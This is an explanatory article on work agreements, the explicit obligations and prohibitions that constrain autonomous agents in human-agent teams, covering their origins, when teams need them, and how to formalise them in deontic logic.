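# Work agreements: obligations and prohibitions for autonomous agents in human-agent teams

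## What a work agreement is and why human-agent teams use one

A work agreement is an explicit rule between two members of a human-agent team, in which people work alongside software agents or robots. The rule requires or forbids one member to do something under stated conditions and leaves other decisions to that member. For example, a soldier and a ground robot searching houses might agree that the robot will report anyone who could be hostile, while the robot still chooses its own route through the building. The idea grew out of research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs make their own decisions and have to coordinate. Many of its worked examples involve military or disaster-response robots, but the problem it addresses now also arises in ordinary office software.

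### Steering an agent without giving every order

People use agents because agents can work for long stretches without instructions. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, 2019) describes a swarm of drones that watches the surroundings of a small, temporary military base. In normal conditions the drones select their own sensors, coordinate their own flight paths and choose what to send to the base commander. A commander who directed every turn would have no attention left for the rest of the base. Having no influence over the drones would be even worse, because some areas are off limits and some sightings need a human decision.

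Much current software handles this by asking for permission. The agent proposes an action, a person clicks yes or no, and the agent carries on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of the prompts that ask about a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing the single-action prompts with an automated check, and most single actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate need not mean carelessness. Still, the large gap probably means that people steer when they see the outline of the work and approve most individual steps with little scrutiny. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises a separate Anthropic study, reports that experienced users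 also tend to stop approving each step and instead interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that repeated approval requests burden users, and that passing a decision to a person does little good if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. They give the example of a personal assistant with access to someone's calendar and email. It may be fine for the assistant to move a routine appointment without asking, but not to cancel an important meeting. They conclude that users should be able to constrain an agent's choices without specifying every action. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that agents that coordinate other agents can do extensive work without step-by-step intervention within a mandate the user has approved, while any commitment beyond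 that mandate goes back to the user. A work agreement records such limits as individual rules.

### The basic terms

An agent is a software system or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that works out its own route around the furniture. *An agent-mediated approach to the support of knowledge sharing in organizations* (Dignum, Dignum and Meyer, 2004) gives two definitions of the word: "one that has the power or authority to act" and "one that takes action at the instigation of another". People who work with an agent want it to meet both definitions, even though the two are in tension.

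An obligation is a rule that requires an action in a given context, and a prohibition is a rule that forbids one. For example, a babysitter must phone the parents if the child runs a fever and may not let strangers in after dark, but these rules don't specify how to spend the rest of the evening.

Van Diggelen and colleagues start from three requirements for effective coordination, and work agreements bear on all of them. One is common ground, which is what team members all believe and know that they all believe, including their conventions. Two housemates have it when each knows that the bins go out on Thursday and knows that the other knows it too. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) describe watching an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander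 could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so they lacked common ground about the event until he called to make sure.

Interpredictability is the ability of team members to predict one another's actions with reasonable accuracy. Drivers depend on it at every junction. Klein and colleagues note that a driver rushing a passenger to hospital might switch on the emergency blinkers to warn others that the usual expectations no longer hold. Directability is the ability of team members to redirect one another's behaviour, as when a passenger asks a taxi driver to take the bridge instead of the tunnel.

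Interpredictability is especially hard to maintain with capable agents. Klein and colleagues call it ironic that making an agent more adaptable may also make it less predictable, and they observe that people who quickly entrust a task to a simple, transparent mechanism hesitate to trust a complex one as much. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* later repeated the warning. An explicit rule offsets part of the problem because teammates know what to expect where the rule applies, provided that the agent follows it.

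### The definition and the claim about autonomy

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO describe a work agreement as a way to constrain the autonomous behaviour of agents. They distinguish obligations from prohibitions. In their example of an obligation, an unmanned ground vehicle, UGV 2, must alert its human teammate whenever it spots a target that could be hostile. In their example of a prohibition, a drone, UAV 3, may not fly over the village.

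These rules don't cover most of what the two machines do. The ground vehicle still decides where to drive, what to inspect first and how to tell a hostile target from a harmless one. The freedom to classify is important because a vehicle that rarely classifies anything as hostile will rarely have to report anything. The drone may circle the village, photograph it from the side or ignore it. But if the shortest route to a suspicious vehicle passes over the village, the drone must take a longer one.

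In the same paper's fuller account, one team member, the debtor, owes the action or restraint to another, the creditor, once some condition holds. In the paper's example, Lawrence must notify his teammate Lisa if he decides to pause his current task for a more urgent one. Lisa can then rearrange her own work, though she has no power to stop him. People can be debtors too, since the rule binds Lawrence just as it would bind a robot in his place.

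Van Diggelen and colleagues claim that such rules let a team direct an agent from outside "without compromising the agent's autonomy". They connect this with the internal autonomy requirement that an organization's rules stay independent of its agents' internal design. Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh similarly write in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* that commitments, which are closely related to work agreements, help to model interactions without compromising the autonomy of the agents involved.

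The claim is puzzling at face value, because the TNO paper itself calls a work agreement a "voluntary restriction" on autonomy. *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, a 2010 paper by van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, equates greater autonomy with greater control over one's own actions and internal state, and concludes that collaboration almost always reduces it. A drone that may not cross the village has fewer options than before. The claim is consistent with these points only if it uses "autonomy" more narrowly, for example to mean the agent's internal way of reaching decisions, or if a restriction the agent consents to does not reduce its autonomy. The claim needs testing, and the TNO paper does not settle it. Its evidence is a prototype in which simulated drones guard a military compound. The prototype shows that a mechanism for work agreements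 can be built, but the paper leaves exploring validation methods for such teams to future work.

### Orders, policies and goals

Orders and work agreements overlap, since Van Diggelen and colleagues treat a request to perform a task as an agreement with a single purpose. The order "Fly back to the command post" is fulfilled once the drone lands, whereas the ban on crossing the village applies to every later flight until someone lifts it. With a standing rule, the commander also doesn't have to notice each time that the village is in the way.

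The drone in such a team also should not carry out orders blindly. Its battery may be too low for the trip, the way back may lead through hostile fire, or it may still have an earlier order to photograph some area. The designers would like the drone to point out the problem, propose an alternative or discuss the matter with the human. They concede that defining precisely what such "soft directives" mean is still a challenge. An agreement made beforehand lets the team have some of the discussion before it is under fire, but does not remove the difficulty of defining them.

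A policy is an enforceable rule for a whole class of agents. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare policies to laws and work agreements to contracts. As a policy, the agreement between Lawrence and Lisa would require all team members to notify their team leader when they switch to a more pressing task. In the 2010 paper, van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues use the rule that robots must beep before they move, to alert people nearby. The rule covers every robot on the team, including any that join later, without a separate agreement for each.

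Work agreements also differ from policies in requiring consent. Klein and colleagues describe policies as a way to regulate a system's behaviour without needing its components to cooperate. A work agreement starts as a proposal, which the prospective debtor may turn down. In practice the distinction is not always sharp. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the two "very similar", and their development software puts "policies (working agreements)" under one tab. Someone who has to judge a rule therefore learns less from its label than from whom it covers and whether the agent could have refused it.

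A goal is an outcome that an agent tries to bring about, such as keeping the surroundings of the base under watch. An agent that drops its own goal may waste effort but breaks no promise, whereas dropping a work agreement fails a particular teammate who was counting on it. Meneguzzi and colleagues therefore treat commitments and goals separately, and planning methods can combine them to work out what an agent should do. An agreement may also oblige the debtor to achieve some objective, which the debtor then pursues as a goal out of duty to someone else. The difference is clearer with prohibitions. UAV 3 flies to watch the area, and the ban on flying over the village limits how it may do that.

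### From the current plan to military doctrine

Work agreements can last for very different lengths of time. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that a short-term agreement can specify the plan a human and an agent are currently following. A longer-term one can contain the rules of engagement, which determine when and how a force may use its weapons. An agreement can also express military doctrine, the general principles on which armed forces operate, and then it lasts for the system's entire lifecycle. Other agreements concern the teamwork itself and set who does which task, how closely a human takes part, or which messages a member must send in which circumstances. UGV 2's duty to notify its human teammate is an example.

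A team's opportunities to revise its agreements depend on its work. A soldier and a robot who search several houses in a row can change their agreements between houses. Underwater vehicles that hunt sea mines can barely communicate while working, so their agreements have to allow for unexpected situations in advance.

Van Diggelen and colleagues emphasise that work agreements are voluntary, which fits the short-lived agreements far better than the longest-lived rules. Rules of engagement, for example, normally apply across a force, and a commander would be very unlikely to let a robot decline them. They look much more like policies written in the same notation than like contracts.

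### Where the idea comes from

Work agreements draw on several lines of research. Work on agent organizations, such as that of Dignum and colleagues, described organizations that have their own goals and norms but let participants keep their own ways of doing things. The idea that one agent owes a duty to another comes from the study of social commitments. Singh (1999) set out the key operations on such commitments in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, and van Diggelen and colleagues cite him for their account of debtor and creditor. Computational policies, including those of the KAoS system that van Diggelen and Bradshaw used, contributed constraints that a computer can enforce. The reason for combining these ideas came from research on automation as a team player. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that many joint systems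 perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative machines, and that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning. Two years later, Klein and colleagues described the Basic Compact, the often tacit agreement by which people commit to working together and repairing misunderstandings. They judged that no automation of the time, or on the horizon, could enter fully into such compacts. A work agreement requires much less, since it replaces a broad and mostly unspoken understanding with a few written rules.

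*Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements* (Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx, 2018) applies work agreements to disaster response, where human-robot teams have to keep adapting who does what. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) still advises planners to include predefined work agreements, which can regulate how team members communicate and can support human control under time pressure. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) studies newer agents that run on large language models and can clarify a goal or request authorization in ordinary conversation. It finds that a shared language makes common ground easier to establish, but warns that without systematic design guidelines such teams risk misunderstandings, misuse of autonomy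 and a lack of common ground.

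## Deciding what needs a rule: shared knowledge and predictable behaviour

Before writing work agreements, a team has to decide which parts of its task need them. A rule for every action would bring back the step-by-step control that agents are meant to make unnecessary, and somebody has to write, learn and update each rule. Rules are most useful where one team member relies on another and cannot safely guess what the other will do.

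### Finding the points where members rely on each other

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) count work as joint only if the people involved intend to work together and their actions depend significantly on each other's. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and then join the halves are working in parallel.

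By this standard, many of an agent's decisions are not joint. Suppose a ground robot searches a house while a soldier waits outside until it has finished. Whether it searches the kitchen or the bedroom first affects nobody else, so a rule about the order would reduce the robot's flexibility without helping the soldier. But if the soldier enters each room as soon as the robot leaves it, the order matters. A practical way to begin is therefore to ask, for each step of the task, what another team member would do differently if the agent acted differently.

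Transitions are usually the steps that deserve the closest look. Klein and colleagues divide joint activity into phases, each with an entry, a body of action and an exit, and describe synchronizing the entries and exits as a major challenge. Relay runners depend on each other most at the handoff, where losing a fraction of a second can decide the race. The soldier and the robot face similar transitions when the robot finishes a room, breaks off its search for something more urgent or needs the soldier to take over.

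Even at these moments a written rule may be unnecessary. People also coordinate by convention, by precedents set earlier in the same job, and by salience, where the state of the work makes the next move obvious. When a surgeon exposes a certain part of the body, the whole surgical team may know what comes next without being told. Klein and colleagues think that long-standing, highly practised teams probably coordinate mostly this way. A newly delivered robot has no precedents with its team and may not detect what the soldier finds obvious, so whoever sets up the agreements has to check that a tacit understanding covers the agent too.

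The same test works for office software. Yurrita and colleagues asked 15 experts to imagine a version of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, that was better at teamwork. The experts wanted it to check with the user when it was unsure of something important, such as whether a food was gluten-free. They also wanted to bar it from making payments or modifying files. But one remarked that users don't want "an explanation for every click". Mistakes about food or payments affect the user directly, whereas very little depends on a single click.

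### The Basic Compact and what agents lack

People can leave so much unsaid because of the Basic Compact, their usually tacit commitment to work together and repair misunderstandings. In Klein and colleagues' fuller account, each party also relaxes some short-term goals for longer-term ones and stays reasonably predictable. Anyone who intends to drop out must tell the others. The parties have to keep renewing the compact as they work.

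Klein and colleagues give the example of a convoy of two cars, simplified from Cohen and Levesque. Bob wants to follow Alice home from a party because he doesn't know the way. Alice then has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid complicated shortcuts. Suppose that a friend made the arrangement and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed to it. When she goes down several side streets, he may decide that she is lost and drive off, while she circles back to look for him. Or Bob may take a wrong turn, and Alice may conclude that he now knows the way. Both drivers behave reasonably given what they believe, but they lose each other because neither has told the other directly that they are driving in convoy and that each must tell the other before leaving it.

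A duty to tell a partner before leaving is easy to write down, and the earlier agreement between Lawrence and Lisa about switching tasks is nearly the same rule. Work agreements can replace only parts of the compact, however, because a general willingness to notice that a partner is confused is much harder to put into a rule. Klein and colleagues observe that some teams deliberately simplify their plans because they know they can't manage complex interactions. A human-agent team can do the same by having its members rely on each other at fewer points and writing a rule for each of those points.

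Adaptable agents make this more pressing because, as described earlier, they may also be less predictable. A drone that replans around the wind, its battery and the other drones' sightings should perform better than one on a fixed route, but its teammates can't predict as easily where it will be in ten minutes. People often predict what a colleague will do by assuming that the colleague sees the situation as they do, and that assumption is much less reliable for a machine that senses and reasons differently. Rules offer a compromise because they let the agent adapt freely except at the few points where somebody else has to plan around it.

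### What a teammate can infer from each kind of rule

A teammate learns from a prohibition what will not happen. If UAV 3 may not fly over the village, a helicopter pilot can cross it without looking out for the drone. The pilot doesn't know where the drone is, but often needs to know only that it isn't over the village.

A teammate who knows an agent's obligations can predict what the agent will do when a given condition holds. If a robot must stop whenever a person steps in front of it, a soldier who steps in front of it can expect it to stop. This helps only if the teammate can tell that the condition holds. The teammate also can't safely infer the condition from the action, because the robot may have stopped for another reason, such as a flat battery.

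A duty to notify is an obligation to send a message about conditions that a teammate can't see. It also lets the teammate infer something when no message comes. Klein and colleagues make this point about shared scripts in general: if a script would lead anyone who sees Y to do X, and a colleague isn't doing X, then Y is probably absent.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much a soldier can learn from silence. Suppose that 10% of sectors hold a hostile target, that a ground vehicle searches every sector, and that it never raises a false alarm. Let *p* be the share of sectors with a hostile target and *d* the share of those targets that the vehicle detects and reports. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent sector is hostile is

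*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

For example, if 100 of 1,000 sectors are hostile, the vehicle is silent about the 900 harmless sectors and every hostile sector it fails to report.

| Hostile targets detected and reported | Hostile sectors that stay silent | All silent sectors | Probability that a silent sector is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 905 | about 0.6% |
| 60% | 40 | 940 | about 4.3% |
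| None, because there is no duty to report | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

The soldier learns nothing from the vehicle's silence unless the vehicle has a duty to report. Even then, how much the soldier learns depends heavily on the vehicle's detection rate, which the rule doesn't mention. If the sectors are independent, a soldier who crosses 20 sectors without a report has roughly a 10% chance of meeting at least one hostile target at the higher detection rate and a 58% chance at the lower one.

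The detection rate in this calculation is the chance that the vehicle notices the target, classifies it as hostile and gets a message through to the soldier. If the vehicle detects 95% of targets but the radio loses half of all messages, the soldier hears about only 47.5% of targets, and the probability that a target is present despite silence rises to about 5.5%. One remedy is to require a message for every sector, including "searched, nothing found", so that silence means something has gone wrong.

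More messages mean more interruptions, however. Klein and colleagues cite aviation accidents to which interruptions contributed, such as when air traffic controllers asked pilots for information during a checklist and the pilots then left out critical steps. To limit interruptions, the drone prototype of van Diggelen and colleagues weighs each message's relevance against the commander's workload to decide whether and how to send it. This is sensible for routine news but conflicts with a duty to notify, because the commander cannot tell whether silence means that there is nothing to report or that the software withheld a report. If a team wants to rely on silence about hostile targets, it should exempt those reports from the filter and let the software choose only how to deliver them.

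### Three teams with different needs

The three military scenarios of van Diggelen and colleagues show how the points of reliance change with the team and its surroundings.

| | Surveillance | House search | Mine hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | A base commander and a swarm of drones | One soldier and one ground robot | The crew of a naval mine hunter and a swarm of underwater vehicles |
| Pace | Calm in normal conditions, with anomalies that are often urgent | Short, repeated searches with high risk and average time pressure | Little time pressure and ample time to prepare |
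| Contact during the task | Possible, but the commander normally follows events only loosely | Regular updates and requests for confirmation | Severely limited under water |
| Main point of reliance | The moment when the commander has to step in | Nearly every step inside the house | What each vehicle does when it cannot ask |

In the surveillance scenario, the commander can ignore the drones most of the time and so knows little about the situation when something goes wrong. The most valuable rules cover the shift from ignoring the drones to working with them, including which sightings the drones must report. In the prototype, the screens stay nearly empty until a suspicious contact appears, and then the camera feeds open so that the commander and the drone can classify it together. A commander who trusts the empty screen is relying on the absence of reports, as the soldier in the calculation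 does.

The soldier and the robot in the house search depend on each other constantly. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore want the robot to behave consistently and suggest that work agreements could enforce this. The soldier also needs to know when the robot's judgement is worse than usual. The inside of an unfamiliar house is hard to predict, so some rules will work badly, but the two can talk during the search and change the rules afterwards.

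The crew in the mine-hunting scenario has neither option once the vehicles are at work. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that poor communication may increase the need for training and clear work agreements, because teammates have to know what to expect from one another while they are out of contact. If their agreements leave a gap, they can't ask each other about it, so each has to act on a guess about the other, and like Alice and Bob they may both guess wrong.

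Poor communication also changes which rules are useful. A duty to notify achieves little if messages can't get through the water, because the crew can't take silence to mean that there are no mines. The team needs rules that a vehicle can follow alone. For example, the crew might require any vehicle that loses contact to finish its lane and surface at an agreed place and time, so that they could plan the pickup without hearing from it.

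The mine hunters also have the best conditions for preparing, because their surroundings are fairly static and predictable, the team is long-standing, and it has plenty of time beforehand. Even so, van Diggelen and colleagues warn that procedures are often insufficient when the real task differs from the one the team trained for. They recommend adding cross-training, in which members swap roles. They cite a 2015 study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, in which swapping roles in an assembly task made the worker's and the robot's models of the task more similar and increased the worker's trust in the robot.

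### Two experiments on conventions and norms

A team might hope that its people and agents will settle into shared habits, as human colleagues do, instead of writing rules. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether this happens with a language model. In their game, one player described an ambiguous figure made of simple shapes and the other had to pick it out of a grid. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten figures, swapping roles every round. The researchers analysed data from 109 students who played with either another student or OpenAI's GPT-5, without being told which. They also had GPT-5 play with a copy of itself.

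Pairs of people chose the right figure 81% of the time in the first ten rounds and 93% in the last ten, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 improved from 56% to 99%, although their descriptions barely shortened, from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs improved from 54% to only about 70%.

One likely reason is that people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. Pairs of people mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 playing with itself relied largely on geometry. In some mixed games, the person proposed a short name and the model did not adopt it. Jones and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 142 people, in which they told some of the GPT-5 partners to use analogies and shorten their descriptions over time. With these instructions, the messages became about as short as those between people, but accuracy and the reuse of words remained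 lower. The researchers conclude that partners also need compatible ways of interpreting what they see.

For work agreements, this suggests that a team should not count on practice alone to produce shared conventions with an agent. The players may not notice that these conventions are missing, since 59% of those with the instructed model believed that their partner was human. Written rules may not be enough either. If a person and a model see different things in the same figure, an agreed name for it may not help much, and a term in a rule, such as "hostile target", could cause the same problem. The evidence comes from one game and a 2025 model running at a low reasoning setting, and newer models may do better. The researchers gave no pair an agreed vocabulary at the start, so the experiment doesn't show how well one would have worked.

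A second experiment did make conventions explicit, though only to the agent. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, built a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. The first to cross gains 50, and a collision wipes out both scores and costs the vehicle a further 100 points and the pedestrian 150. Across 3,456 games among 96 people, smooth crossings differed from bad ones in that the outcome became clear early, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position or speed tended to go first.

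The first of these properties is close to a measure of interpredictability. At each moment, a neural network estimated the probabilities *pᵢ* of three outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision), and the researchers computed the entropy −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. Entropy is about 1.6 bits when all three outcomes are equally likely and falls towards zero as one becomes certain. It fell quickly in the best games and stayed high until late in games that ended in a collision.

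Yang and colleagues then wrote the three principles into a language model's instructions. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small, fast network to imitate its decisions and tested it with 24 new people, who played 72 games each against four versions of the agent. With the norms, the combined score of agent and human was nearly four times as high as with the basic instructions and 43% higher than the average for two people. The fourfold gain mostly reflects how poor the basic version was, since an agent with simple instructions to put safety first scored within about 12% of the norm-guided one. Still, the human players also earned their highest scores with the norm-guided agent.

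The result supports telling an agent explicitly how its human partners coordinate. In games between agents, those that had learned only by imitating human play never matched the norm-guided agent. Agents that played against copies of themselves also scored lower without the principle about relative advantage, because they had no basis for deciding who should yield. A work agreement can settle that by naming who goes first. However, the people in this experiment never saw or agreed to the norms, which described what successful human players already did. The experiment therefore offers much less support for a written rule that asks people to change their habits.

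### Turning a written rule into common ground

A rule becomes common ground only when team members know it and know that the others know it, so putting it in a shared file is not enough. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call the process by which people establish that they have understood what someone said, and so make it part of their common ground, "grounding". According to Klein and colleagues, the recipient of a message must first attend to it, then perceive its contents, understand it and act on it. An email can fail at the first step because of a computer virus, or at the second because a busy recipient opens it and never reads the details. A work agreement can fail at any of the same steps.

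With agents, the first steps can look easier than they are, because software can load a file of rules instantly. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files of background information for agents raised running costs without generally improving task success. It also cites Shaikh and colleagues (2024), who found that language models take fewer steps than people to establish mutual understanding and seem to proceed as if it already exists. An agent may therefore accept a vague rule without asking what it means.

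People read the same words differently too. Lindley and colleagues followed a scientific team that kept its notes, definitions and specifications in a shared repository. The team had an agent ask its members structured questions before an analysis, and three people once gave three different answers to the same question, a disagreement that the shared files had not revealed. Members of a second team, which did machine-learning research, believed they were pursuing the same objective but had subtly different views of its priorities or of what would count as success.

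A team can use the same method on its work agreements. Before the search, the soldier and the robot could each classify a few test cases, such as a man carrying a shovel at dusk or a parked car with its engine running. If the soldier would want a report about the car and the robot would not send one, they do not yet share the rule, even if both have confirmed they understand it.

Rules also go out of date. Lindley and colleagues kept goals, specifications and eventually 186 meeting transcripts in their own shared environment, and their agents consulted the goals and specifications first. The team often changed its thinking in meetings without updating those documents. An agent can then follow the written record faithfully and do something that nobody wants any more. The researchers describe a cycle in which a team builds a shared basis for action, acts on it, drifts apart and has to rebuild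 it. They base this on two small groups and their own experience, all in office work, and have not yet tested it as a method.

Constant checking would use up the attention that the rules were supposed to save. Lindley and colleagues suggest concentrating checks on moments when the team is about to act on something whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. For example, when a second soldier takes over between houses, the robot may still hold a rule that it agreed with the first. The second soldier may then read the robot's silence as a sign of safety without knowing which targets it has agreed to report.

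## Writing an obligation or a prohibition precisely

A soldier who takes over between houses needs to know whom the robot must alert, about what, how quickly and for how long. The instruction "tell the soldier about hostile targets" leaves all of this open. People can use common sense to fill such gaps, but a program relies on whatever its developer assumed. If a machine has to follow a rule and somebody may later have to check it, each part of the rule needs an explicit value.

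### The parts of a rule

Mioch and colleagues looked for the smallest set of concepts that can express work agreements adequately, and settled on six: creditor, debtor, antecedent, consequent, lifespan and acceptance. They developed the framework in TRADR, a European project on robots for disaster response. *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues, 2018) describes how the parts fit together in the project's software.

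Every agreement needs at least one debtor and one creditor, and nobody can be both in the same agreement. Either role can be held by several parties, so a robot can owe a report to a whole team. The creditor need not be the person who benefits. In Singh's example from Japanese society, people repay a debt to their parents by caring for their own children. Similarly, villagers may enjoy the quiet when a drone is banned from flying nearby, but if the base commander is the creditor, the commander can lift the ban without asking them.

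The antecedent is the condition that activates the agreement. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues distinguish an accepted agreement, to which both sides have committed themselves, from an active one, whose antecedent has also come true. A robot may accept a reporting duty in the morning and owe no reports all day because the antecedent never comes true. The agent's software has to work out when an agreement becomes active, so the antecedent must be a condition the software can check.

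The consequent is what the debtor owes. In TRADR it is a task, which the debtor carries out or adopts as a goal. This suits obligations better than prohibitions, because a drone that must stay away from a village has no task to complete. In the definition by van Diggelen and colleagues, the consequent can also be a restraint.

Lifespan and deadline are easy to confuse. The lifespan determines when the agreement stops applying, while the deadline determines how long the debtor has to act once the antecedent comes true. In TRADR, an agreement without a lifespan applies generally. If a babysitter works until midnight and must phone within ten minutes of noticing a fever, the duty's lifespan ends at midnight and its deadline is ten minutes. Mioch and colleagues do not include deadlines among their six concepts, but van Diggelen and colleagues need them because they define a violation as the debtor's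 failure to deliver in time.

The acceptance entry records that the parties have agreed to the rule. Without it, the robot cannot tell a binding rule from a draft. A later section describes the procedure for reaching agreement.

Singh's 1999 notation for a commitment adds a context group. He writes C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*), where *x* is the debtor, *y* the creditor, *G* the context group and *p* the discharge condition, which ends the commitment once it comes true. The context group is the organization within which the commitment exists, and the debtor and creditor can take their disputes to it. If a robot sends a report late because the radio failed, somebody has to decide whether to excuse the delay, and a team should name that person before the first dispute.

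Singh also wants people to judge the discharge condition by the facts, unless it explicitly mentions somebody's state of mind. He distinguishes a commitment to make the sky green from a commitment to make the sky *appear* green to the creditor. Similarly, "UGV 2 sends an alert" and "the soldier knows about the target" are different conditions, because a vehicle with a broken radio can fulfil the first without the soldier hearing anything.

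### Obligatory, forbidden and permitted

Van Diggelen and colleagues base work agreements on deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties and permissions, because it allows software to reason about rules and verify them. The basic notation is short. O(*p*) means that *p* is obligatory, and F(*p*) means that *p* is forbidden. Forbidding something is the same as requiring its absence, and permitting it means not forbidding it:

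F(*p*) = O(not *p*)

P(*p*) = not F(*p*)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces definitions of this kind back to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. These definitions sort everything an agent might do into three classes. For UAV 3, flying over the village is forbidden and answering a call from the commander might be obligatory. Photographing the village from the side is optional, as is anything else the rules neither require nor forbid.

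Logical necessity implies that *p* is true, but the obligation O(*p*) does not, because agents can break rules. The helicopter pilot who crosses the village without looking out for UAV 3 is therefore trusting the drone to comply.

If permission is the absence of a prohibition, the agent may also, by default, do whatever nobody has forbidden. *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, a later paper by Singh about a network of shared ocean instruments, adds explicit authorizations. If the owner of an instrument authorizes a colleague to use it between 7 and 9 p.m., using it at 10 p.m. is a violation even though nobody banned it. The permissive default gives an agent far more freedom and suits choices such as a search route. For firing a weapon or spending a user's money, a team would be wise to forbid whatever it has not authorized, since nobody can list every harmful use in advance.

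### Why a plain "if" causes trouble

Most work agreements contain a condition. Let *h* stand for "UGV 2 detects a hostile target" and *r* for "UGV 2 reports it". Singh points out that philosophers have written this kind of conditional duty in two ways. Georg Henrik von Wright put the whole conditional inside the obligation, O(*h* → *r*), while Arthur Prior put only the action inside it, *h* → O(*r*). Both versions go wrong because, in elementary logic, "*h* → *r*" is true whenever *h* is false or *r* is true, even if the two are unrelated.

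Under O(*h* → *r*), the vehicle must ensure that it either detects nothing or sends a report, so it could comply by switching off its camera. If it does detect a target, a duty to report still doesn't follow, because the standard rules of deontic logic derive O(*r*) from O(*h* → *r*) and O(*h*), but not from O(*h* → *r*) and the fact *h*.

The formula gives even worse results when the condition is itself forbidden. Let *v* stand for "UAV 3 flies over the village". In standard deontic logic, anything that follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. "Not *v*" logically implies "*v* → *q*" for any *q*, so the ban O(not *v*) implies O(*v* → *q*). It is then obligatory that if UAV 3 flies over the village, it photographs every house, and also obligatory that if it does fly over, it photographs none.

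Prior's version does better when UGV 2 detects a hostile target, because *h* and *h* → O(*r*) together yield O(*r*). But while *h* is false, *h* → O(anything) is true. So when the vehicle detects no hostile target, "if UGV 2 detects a hostile target, it must open fire" would count as a true statement about its duties. A program that only checked whether such formulas were true couldn't tell which duties the team had agreed to.

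A puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows that mixing the two versions does not help. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that he tells them he is coming if he goes. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them that. In fact, he stays at home. The four statements seem perfectly consistent. With *g* for going and *t* for telling, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives their most natural translation:

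1. O(*g*)
2. O(*g* → *t*)
3. not *g* → O(not *t*)
4. not *g*

Lines 1 and 2 imply O(*t*), and lines 3 and 4 imply O(not *t*). Jones therefore must tell his neighbours and must not tell them, which standard deontic logic rules out as a contradiction. Writing both conditionals in the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant, because *g* → O(*t*) follows from line 4 alone and O(not *g* → not *t*) from line 1.

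A plain "if" handles fallback rules badly, and human-agent teams run into this problem whenever they write one. For example, a commander who bans a drone from the village will also want to settle what it should do if wind blows it there anyway, such as leave by the shortest route and report.

The remedy is to give the antecedent its own field, outside the formula. Logicians do something similar with a two-place operator, O(*r* | *h*), which means that *r* is obligatory given *h*. In Singh's later format, every norm has a subject, an object, a context, an antecedent and a consequent. For a commitment, the subject is the debtor and the object is the creditor. Software can then treat the antecedent as a trigger that puts the duty into force. The format also allows one norm to refer to the violation of another. In Singh's example, an organization commits to compensating a creditor if a debtor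 breaks a commitment. Similarly, the drone's fallback rule can use "UAV 3 has violated the no-fly rule" as its antecedent.

### Why the two types need different checks

The equation F(*p*) = O(not *p*) leaves out time, as Singh's 1999 definitions do for simplicity. This causes a problem when someone has to check whether an agent has followed a rule. One report before the deadline satisfies a duty to report. If a program checked "not over the village" the same way, a drone parked on the ground at 6 a.m. would satisfy the rule for the whole day and could fly over the village at noon without violating it.

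An obligation that becomes active at time *a* and has its deadline at time *d* requires the action at one moment at least:

there is a time *t* between *a* and *d* at which the debtor performs the action.

A prohibition that runs from time *s* to time *e* covers every moment:

at every time *t* between *s* and *e*, the debtor does not perform the action.

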